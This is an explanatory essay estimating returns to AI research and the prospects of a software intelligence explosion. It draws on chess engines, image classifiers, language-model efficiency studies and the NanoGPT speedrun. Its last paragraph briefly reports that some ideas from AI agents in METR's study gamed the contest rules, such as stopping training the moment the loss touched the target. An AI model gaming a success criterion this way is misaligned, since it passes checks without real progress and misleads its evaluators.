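In the equation for a technology that supplies its own researchers, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). With the best estimates for chess, each doubling of efficiency would reduce the growth rate by about 6 percent. After ten doublings, the software would be a thousand times as efficient and still improving at more than half its original rate. At the top of the interval, with λ unchanged, growth would be about a third faster after ten doublings. At the bottom, it would have dropped to less than a tenth of its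 original rate. The chess data are therefore consistent with a mild acceleration or a severe slowdown, but hardly with an explosive acceleration.

This is only an analogy, because chess engines don't write their own code. Epoch AI considers the result weak evidence against runaway progress in AI, provided AI research resembles chess engine research.

The usual shortcut divides the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency, 55 percent, by the annual growth in the number of tests, 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. But if r is 0.83, that growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. In that case, Stockfish was still benefiting from its early years, when good changes were easier to find, and its progress should slow considerably unless testing grows faster.

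Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the test counts helped explain progress. If research effort had no influence on progress, their equation would fit this much better than one that ignores effort only about four times in a thousand by chance. They then fitted the equation to the first 80 percent of the measurements and used it to predict the rest. The version with test counts assigned the later results about 16 times the probability that the version without them did. That is a small advantage when spread over some fifty measurements, and they warn that a different specification might overturn the result.

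Faster progress could also cause more research effort, since developers and volunteers may run more tests when Stockfish is improving quickly and there seems to be more to gain. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding a factor that changes research effort but can't affect progress in any other way, such as an unrelated cut in funding. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in chess but didn't find one. They could not say whether the problem makes their estimate too high or too low.

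### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with handwritten formulas, which might add points for a well-protected king or subtract them for an isolated pawn. That year the developers began replacing these formulas with NNUE, a neural network that learns its scoring rules from many example positions and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor during the search. Stockfish's strength jumped at once, and the jump is the most noticeable feature of its record.

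By then the project had spent seven years finding small improvements, and extrapolating from them would not have predicted what came next. The new method also gave developers new things to work on, such as the network's design and the positions used to train it. Karmarkar's interior-point method had done something similar for linear programming in 1984.

In Jones's equation with a fixed β, ideas get harder to find along a smooth curve, so the fitted model can account for such a jump only as exceptional luck. Erdil and colleagues used the model to simulate other histories of Stockfish, and jumps of that size were uncommon. One jump in about ten years of data is not enough to estimate how often jumps happen, so a forecast from the fitted curve could be far too pessimistic about a field where a new approach remains to be found.

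The idea for NNUE, however, came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it drew on decades of research on neural networks. None of that research appears in Fishtest's records. To the extent that the fit attributes the jump to Stockfish's testers, it overstates how productive their work was.

### The falling cost of recognizing images

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat." Researchers have long compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet was far more accurate on ImageNet than competing classifiers, and much of the field switched to neural networks as a result.

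In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published a study of how much computation it took to train a classifier as accurate as AlexNet. By 2019 it took 44 times less than in 2012, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. A fixed target makes the comparison easy to understand, but it can miss part of the progress because some techniques save far more computation in large systems than in small ones, and by 2019 a classifier that matched AlexNet was a small system.

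In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu built a statistical model that predicts a classifier's accuracy from the resources used to train it, and used it to estimate the average contribution of better methods across all levels of accuracy. They found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. The 95 percent interval ran from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to annual improvements ranging from eightfold down to 40 percent.

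The method Erdil and colleagues applied to chess needs many measurements, and for image classifiers they had only this average rate. So they used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as evidence comes in. Their starting range for r was deliberately wide, from about 0.03 to 37 and centered on 1. For research effort, they counted everyone who had published a paper on computer vision and deep learning. They estimated r at 1.44, with a 90 percent range of 0.82 to 2.42.

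That range looks narrower than the evidence justifies, because the calculation uses a halving time of 9 months and ignores the uncertainty around it. With the same author count, a halving time of 4 months would give an r of about 3.3, and one of 25 months would give about 0.5. The 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found would give roughly 0.8, which is below the threshold.

The threshold of r = 1 may also not apply here, because these studies measured the computation needed to train a classifier, not to run it. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill explain that a measure of training efficiency fits the model only if developers use the saved computation to train more capable systems, and the research those systems can do grows in proportion to the computation used to train them.

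### Estimates from counts of papers

Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise with the number of published papers as the measure of research effort. They prefer papers to people because more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimate of r for computer vision is 1.26, with a 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09, according to a list of published values in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The same list includes an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also for computer vision, of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. (Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is higher.)

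The evidence is weaker still for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Florian Dorner found that the practice such programs needed to reach a given level of skill halved every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. Erdil and colleagues used that rate and a count of authors to estimate r at 1.58, with a 90 percent range of 0.46 to 3.67. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate, which again uses papers, lies between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives that range for the three areas of AI that Ho and Whitfill studied. Needing less practice fits the model less closely than needing less computation for training, because a program can learn from fewer attempts while using more computation on each.

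The separate values of β and λ behind these estimates aren't believable. For image classifiers, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.41, with a range of 0.29 to 6.02. At the central value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.7 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the two parameters is more reliable than either one.

### How the measure of effort changes r

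A short calculation shows how much the estimate of r depends on whether research effort is measured in papers, people or computing power. Growth rates here are in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm, so one doubling a year is 0.69 log points a year. A technology that doubles in efficiency every nine months grows by 0.92 log points a year. The shortcut estimate of r is 0.92 divided by the growth rate of research effort.

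| Measure of research effort | Growth, log points per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI industry | 0.21 | over 4 |
| Authors of computer vision papers | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Computer vision papers | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI staff | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI staff and computing power combined | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI spending on computing power | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The growth rates for authors and papers are calculated from the published estimates of r. The OpenAI figures come from Ho and Whitfill, and the industry figure comes from Tadepalli. The combined measure gives computing power a two-thirds weight because Ho and Whitfill estimate that it makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending.

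The last three rows divide progress in image classification by OpenAI figures that cover the years since late 2022, after most of that progress had happened, so they are not serious estimates for that field. But they show how easily the answer crosses the threshold, since r falls from over 4 to 0.7 even though progress is the same in every row.

None of these measures is clearly the right one. Counts of papers miss ideas from other fields and the work of people who train systems without publishing. Measuring a single company's staff and computing power leaves out the academic research it uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the leading companies, so a measure that included both would grow more slowly than one based on companies alone and give a higher r.

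If research effort includes computing power, automated researchers would increase only the thinking part of it. Under a simple assumption about how thinking and experiments combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that acceleration would require an r of about 3 instead of 1. None of their central estimates is that high.

### Estimates from 2026

Tadepalli's paper, from October 2026, gives a new estimate for AI software as a whole. It averages four published rates of progress, with a weight of one-sixth on the nine-month figure for image classifiers and one-half on a measure of the cost of running language models. The average happens to be 0.92 log points a year, the same as the rate for image classifiers alone. Dividing it by staff growth at leading AI companies, 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

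Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty in both growth rates, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper lists the estimates from 2024 and 2025 for chess and image classification without revising them. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues also relied on Ho and Whitfill's values when they judged that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an acceleration, but they cautioned that the data were limited.

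## Training and running language models

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next, and developers build chatbots, coding agents and automated researchers on that ability. Better methods can reduce the computation needed to train a model or to run it. The threshold of r = 1 applies to the efficiency of running models, but most of the evidence concerns training.

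### The first estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly the computation needed to train an equally good model had fallen. They gathered test results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough detail to use. They judged each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Their starting point was a formula from earlier research:

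loss = E + P ÷ N^p + Q ÷ D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from using too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from using too little text. P, Q, p and q are constants.

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text, and that each effect grows by a constant percentage a year. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text, so the two effects multiply. If better methods doubled the effective size of a model every two years and the effective amount of text every year, effective computation would rise eightfold in two years, or double every eight months.

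The actual estimate was close to this invented one. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a decline of 0.99 log points a year (about 0.6 to 1.9). Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold in the computation needed.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace had changed by comparing progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was small for all but 2017. They found no strong evidence of a large speed-up and no sign of a slowdown.

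The 22,000-fold figure warrants caution because no two models in the data differ in efficiency by nearly that much. Developers also adopted better methods as they built larger models, so the two effects are hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill later criticized the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. He argued that correcting for it might cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

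Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, reviewed the later estimates in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Their central values run from 3-fold to 16-fold a year, with very wide ranges. Some estimates come from comparing how much computation earlier and later models with similar scores used, a method that can be very inaccurate when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

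Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. But Ho finds such a rate suspicious. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year it should be about a million times as efficient, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that.

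### A few innovations that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one innovation at a time with an older technique, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by less than half. All the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for techniques they had not tested raised the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

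Gundlach and colleagues then repeated part of the comparison at different scales by training both LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, process a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. Most developers have since switched to the Transformer, which can use all the earlier words directly when it processes each new one. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training computation.

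The small difference between those exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow with computation. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. In the experiments, it was about 8-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the scale of models trained in 2023, it reaches several hundred-fold.

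The other important change was in how to divide additional computation between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of it into bigger models. By their formula, a hundredfold increase in computation should go into a model about 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that model size and text should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each for the same increase. The earlier advice did little harm to small models but wasted more and more computation as models grew.

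| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total corresponds to 0.74 log points a year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a scale of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by 2023 standards, a decade of better methods produced a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over the same period.

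These results affect r, the returns to research, because the gain from a scale-dependent innovation keeps growing without further research. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then did nothing but buy more chips would have appeared to get more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. Dividing that gain by the growth of research effort wrongly attributes the effect of an old idea to new research. Without the two scale-dependent changes, progress falls to 0.09 log points a year.

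That figure understates what researchers achieved, because they also had to invent the Transformer. It is closer to what they would have achieved if nobody had found anything like it. If the stock of chips were fixed, the gains from existing scale-dependent ideas would stop growing. But a new scale-dependent idea would deliver its full gain immediately, because the chips it needs would already be there. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) therefore concludes that such innovations can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

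Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers, which is a growth rate of zero.

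However, the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends across roughly five orders of magnitude of computation. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Tadepalli, citing the same study, gives a total of 6,930-fold but the same 2.6-fold gain for the part that doesn't depend on scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and very little time learning how to train large LSTMs. With equal effort, LSTMs might scale better, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage.

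### Better training data

None of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues varied the training text, which may have improved more than the models. Ho's essay for Epoch AI bases this suggestion on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and add text written by other models for the tasks they care about.

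A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 percent of the computation to train. The 3 percent leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities but doesn't by itself show how to train a better model than the best one available.

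Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the two sources of progress separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations each, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

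Both replacements together improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or 0.45 log points. Over six years that is a gain of about 15-fold, barely more than the gain from data alone and much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give. The gains partly overlap, as in the experiments with single innovations.

Gundlach and colleagues had estimated the gain from data at no more than about 3-fold, based on a 2024 comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues in which most older web collections were within that factor of each other. This need not conflict with Patel and Han's figure, because they included newer collections and tested whether models could answer questions. Better filtering may help more with answering questions than with predicting ordinary web text.

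Patel and Han doubt that their result would hold for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so it needs to train on the best text, while a large one can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. They also note that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of the web. Researchers can filter a fixed archive only so well, which makes this a direct example of fishing out. New text from experts or from other models could add to the supply, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

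If data explains most of the progress, more of the gain came from research and less from buying chips, because someone had to work out which text to keep. Automated researchers might be good at that work too, since they could try many filters on small models and keep the best. But according to Ho's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and staff counts exclude the people at other companies who produce it. If that spending grew faster than staff, research effort has grown faster than the usual measures show, and r is lower.

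### The cost of running a model

The best available estimate of running efficiency comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the amount of text each model read and wrote while taking a test, which gives the full cost of the test. The price per word alone would understate the cost of newer models, many of which write much longer answers.

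Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. To limit this effect, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep prices near cost. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware for a given amount of computation got 30 percent cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a 3.22-fold yearly fall, or 1.17 log points, that cheaper hardware does not explain.

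The 90 percent interval runs from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold, and the estimate rests on only 35 prices. A competition mathematics test gave nearly the same rate, 3.28-fold. But the result depends on leaving out models that were worse value than earlier ones. When all open-weight models are included, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA score did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that customers normally choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and that developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or other abilities.

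The rate at which costs fall also varies with the level of performance. Before adjusting for hardware, and with commercial models included, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average of the two may not reflect how fast costs fall for the abilities that AI research requires. The cost of running the top-scoring model at any given time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If only the newest models can do useful research, few copies of them may be running at first, no matter how cheap last year's models have become.

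Some of the saving came from spending more on training. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or distill a large one, to get the same performance at a lower running cost. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running costs takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making that trade indefinitely, so 1.17 is probably too high an estimate of what better ideas alone contributed.

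### Are ideas getting harder to find?

By the economists' measure, ideas for improving language models are rapidly getting harder to find. OpenAI's staff has more than doubled each year since late 2022, growing by about 0.85 log points a year. The 2024 study found no slowdown in efficiency growth up to 2023, and prices for 2024 and 2025 suggest a similar rate. If efficiency growth was steady, research productivity fell by the same 0.85 log points a year, or 57 percent (e^−0.85 ≈ 0.43), compared with 6.8 percent a year for computer chips.

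Over three years, that is a 13-fold fall in research productivity. The evidence that efficiency grew steadily is weak, because the studies measure different things and none tracks efficiency year by year. But even if efficiency growth had doubled over those three years, research productivity would still have fallen more than 6-fold. Staff counts also include people who don't do research, but the fall would disappear only if the number of researchers had stayed nearly constant while the company grew 13-fold.

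This fall is fast mostly because of hiring, as with the hypothetical software whose efficiency and workforce both doubled every year. We can infer from the fall that β, the difficulty parameter, is above zero, but not whether r is above 1.

### Three estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill made the first estimate by counting papers about language processing and deep learning. Combined with the efficiency trend from the 2024 study, the count gave an r of 1.89, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The whole range is above 1, and 1.89 is the highest of their central estimates for the three areas of AI they studied. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by r gives an approximate growth rate for the number of papers of 0.99 ÷ 1.89 = 0.52 log points a year, which means the number doubled every 16 months.

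Their second estimate replaces papers with the staff and computing power of OpenAI. They took efficiency growth to be 1.1 log points a year, and they combined growth of 1.3 in spending on computing power with growth of 0.85 in staff:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

The weight of 0.67 is their estimate of the share of research spending that goes to computing power. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries, which gives a share of 59 percent. The share rises to about 75 percent if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their company stock and a broader set of research costs. The weight of 0.67 is the midpoint. The choice of share has little effect on r, which is 0.99 with the lower share and 0.93 with the higher one. How easily researchers can replace computing power matters more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks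 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reached opposite answers on this with two versions of its model.

The third estimate is Tadepalli's r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It divides efficiency growth by staff growth of 0.86, which assumes that researchers are the only input. The efficiency rate is an average of four figures:

1.17 ÷ 2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) ÷ 6 = 0.92

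The 1.17 is the rate for running costs. The 0.99 comes from the 2024 study, and the 0.92 comes from image classifiers. The 0.09 is the part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale.

That average combines quantities that differ by a factor of 13. If running efficiency is what matters, there is a case for using 1.17 alone, which gives an r of 1.36. If much of the progress in training came from larger budgets, the 0.99 includes gains that the 0.09 is meant to exclude, and averaging the two doesn't settle which is right. So 1.07 is close to the threshold partly because of the weights Tadepalli chose, and not only because of the evidence.

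The next table shows how r changes with the measure of efficiency. The last two columns divide each rate by growth in OpenAI's staff (0.85) and by growth in staff and computing power combined (1.15).

| Measure of efficiency | Log points per year | r, staff only | r, staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, scale-independent changes only | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training, small models with newer recipes and data | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
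| Training, experiments extended to 2023 scale | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Training, statistical estimate from 231 models | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running, open-weight models on GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Training and post-training, Ho's best guess | 2.30 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

These figures are rough because most of the efficiency rates cover earlier years than the OpenAI data. They also include no discount for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. With λ, the duplication parameter, set to one, the three published estimates imply a β of 0.53, 1.04 and 0.93. Ideas for language models would then be getting harder to find at a faster rate than ideas for chips (β of 0.2), but at a much slower rate than ideas in the American economy as a whole (β of just over 3).

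### Which way the errors point

Ho and Whitfill note that their OpenAI figures leave out ideas from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly, so the true r is probably above 0.96. The difference may be small, because many ideas that work on a university's computers fail in the largest models.

Counts of language papers also leave out research in other fields and work by people who don't publish. Transformers, for example, rely on residual connections, which let information bypass some of the layers in a network, and that technique owes much to research on image recognition. The number of computer vision papers grew by roughly 0.73 log points a year, faster than the number of language papers, so including them would lower r. Using the vision rate for all the papers would lower r from 1.89 to about 1.4, but that would overcorrect, since many vision papers have nothing to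 do with language. The estimate of 1.89 is also too high if the number of people who train models without publishing has grown faster than the number of papers.

Another problem is that all three estimates rely on average growth rates, because nobody has a yearly record of efficiency like the one for chess engines. Dividing average rates gave an r that was much too high for Stockfish, but it could give one that is too low for language models. When hiring suddenly speeds up, as it did at AI companies after late 2022, Jones's equation implies that efficiency growth takes time to catch up. Until it does, dividing efficiency growth by the growth in staff understates r.

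Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, add to the uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI both cite an estimate that the first ones performed about as well on certain science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation. That gain is 2.3 log points, or more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The studies of training efficiency mostly leave it out, so their estimates of r are too low to that extent. But reasoning models also cost more to run, so the gain in running efficiency is smaller. The price study already accounts for this because it counts all the text a model generates during the test.

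Benchmarks create an error in the other direction, because developers can tune models to do well on popular tests without making them equally good at other work. Efficiency estimates based on test scores are then too high. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks.

Further statistical analysis of the same historical models can't do much about these problems, because scale, data and methods all improved together. Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed experiments in which researchers could hold the training text fixed to see how much progress comes from methods, or give randomly chosen teams different computing budgets and compare what they discover. Patel and Han's study, published ten months later, is an experiment of the first kind. Its largest training runs used less than a thousandth of the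 computation that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of leading models in 2023.

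## Public speed records in language-model training, and what AI agents add

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and train the model until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. They may change almost anything except the training text. Because the hardware and target are fixed, it is easier to see what single ideas contribute. Each record comes with its code and a description, so the contest has produced a list of ideas and the time each one saved.

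The target comes from a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2024, which took 45 minutes to match the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Contestants must repeat their runs enough times to show that a program reaches the target on average (Jordan, *Modded-NanoGPT*, 2024).

| Period | Training time | Speed-up | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 2.9 min | 15-fold | 13% |
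| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.0 min to 1.4 min | 2.1-fold | 1.3% |
| March to October 2026 | 86 s to 39.9 s | 2.2-fold | – |
| Late October 2026 | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 6-fold | 83% (one record) |

(The step from 2.9 to 3.0 minutes reflects a change in the timing rules.)

Progress almost stopped in the first half of 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, before the record time fell by a fifth that summer and autumn. By March 2026, contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. That October, Brunborg (2026) described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* a single change that produced a larger speedup than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. An n-gram is a short run of consecutive words, and one of the oldest ways to predict the next word is to look up which words followed the same run elsewhere. Brunborg's program gives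 the network hints from n-grams, which makes training about 400 times as fast as in May 2024.

### Inventions, borrowed ideas and small adjustments

METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI agents can do, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole speedup of about 31 times.

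Simple changes often saved a lot of time. Record 12 cut training time by 30 percent, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of the PyTorch software library that helps models handle long texts efficiently. Another record saved almost 5 percent by lowering the maximum size of the model's scores for possible next words from 30 to 15.

The best-known invention is Muon, which cut the time by 21 percent in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. An ordinary adjustment tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon makes it about equally large in all of them, so the model also learns from weaker signals. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which the chips do quickly. Jordan traces the approximation to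 a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and many of the details to an earlier speed contest for image classifiers, so Muon depended partly on work that doesn't appear in this contest's records.

Muon was the only invention used in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records used inventions. Contestants first caught up with published research and then had to come up with more ideas of their own.

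Some of these ideas also work in larger models. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Jordan also applied the contest's October 2024 program to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as in the contest. The resulting model matched the full-sized GPT-2 and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program. This 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the speedup on the small model, which by then trained about 3.5 times as fast as at the start. In January 2026, Karpathy reported that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019 (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). He also reported that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in cost.

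But Jordan expects other methods, including the limit on word scores, to fail at larger scales. Training time can also fall without any reduction in computation if a program keeps the chips busier. METR cites two analyses that found the computation needed to train GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019, close to the 57 percent annual efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured for small models.

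### Smaller gains at a steady cost

The average gain per record fell from 13 percent to 1.3 percent, but this drop alone doesn't show that ideas got harder to find, because the amount of work behind each record varies. Record 5 combined several known techniques and saved 32 percent, while many later contestants submitted one small change at a time.

In July 2026, a second study by METR (2026) estimated the hours of work behind 82 records. Two of the most prolific contributors said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 percent. METR then had a language model use the code and public discussion to estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled up the estimates to match the contributors' reports. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each 1 percent improvement cost around $200 of labor up to about record 19, and about $2,500, or 16 hours,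 after that.

The cost then stayed at about that level while the program roughly doubled in speed. METR infers that the difficulty parameter β was close to zero over this stretch, but doubts this would hold over a wider range.

The full record gives a very different answer. The first $50,000 of labor made training about 14 times as fast, and the next $200,000 made it only another 2.3 times as fast. Fitting Jones's equation to both periods, with the duplication parameter λ set to one, gives a β of about 1.9 and returns to research, r, of about 0.5. The early progress was cheap largely because contestants borrowed ideas that others had spent years developing. If we could count that work, the early cost would be higher and β would be lower.

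The estimate near zero is also doubtful. The contributors told METR that they had become more skilled and built better tools, while fewer ideas remained. Their improved skills and tools may have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. One contributor had also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that contributors reported for the six records METR asked about. METR's cost estimate leaves these hours out, so we can't tell from it whether they increased over time.

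Neither value of β would have predicted Brunborg's record. At $2,500 per 1 percent, a sixfold speed-up should have cost about $450,000 in labor, nearly twice METR's estimate for all the records up to April 2026. The neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 was a similar surprise after years of small improvements. However, n-gram hints may help a large model much less. A small network that trains for a few seconds probably learns mostly common word sequences, so supplying them can replace much of its training. A large model learns those sequences anyway and spends most of its training on harder things.

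### What AI agents have found

Like a contestant, an AI agent can change the program, run it and keep the change if it helps. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, collect several early successes. One is AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025 in which language models rewrite a program, automatic tests score the new versions, and the next round starts from the best ones. It made an important routine in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, though training as a whole sped up by less because the routine does only part of the work. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing power.

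In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an agent experiment on a small language model using training runs of about five minutes on one chip. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent, or roughly half a percent each. Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the program by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Most adjusted existing settings. Some changed only the random seed, which can improve a score by luck without improving the method.

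By April 2026, the speedrun's official history credited AI agents with four records. Cunningham and Shetty give figures for two of them, which saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, slightly less than the average record of the period. METR found these contributions similar in depth to recent human ones. One agent found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had overlooked for months. But humans co-submitted all four records, and nobody has published how much they guided the agents or how many attempts failed. The history could also understate AI's role, because it doesn't show how much contestants used AI assistants for records submitted under their own names.

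In its July study, METR gave six agents up to $10,000 each to improve record 78 without human help. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could reproduce. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR also calculated the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same speed-up, which it calls the expenditure horizon. This was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. With a larger budget, people would have achieved more than the agent.

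The amounts depend heavily on METR's estimate of what human improvements cost. If each 1 percent improvement cost people $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400. The agents also spent money inefficiently, with 70 to 90 percent of most budgets going to experiments.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas but called most of them "fiddling with knobs." The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training text. Some of the rejected ideas exploited the rules, for example by ending training as soon as the loss touched the target.

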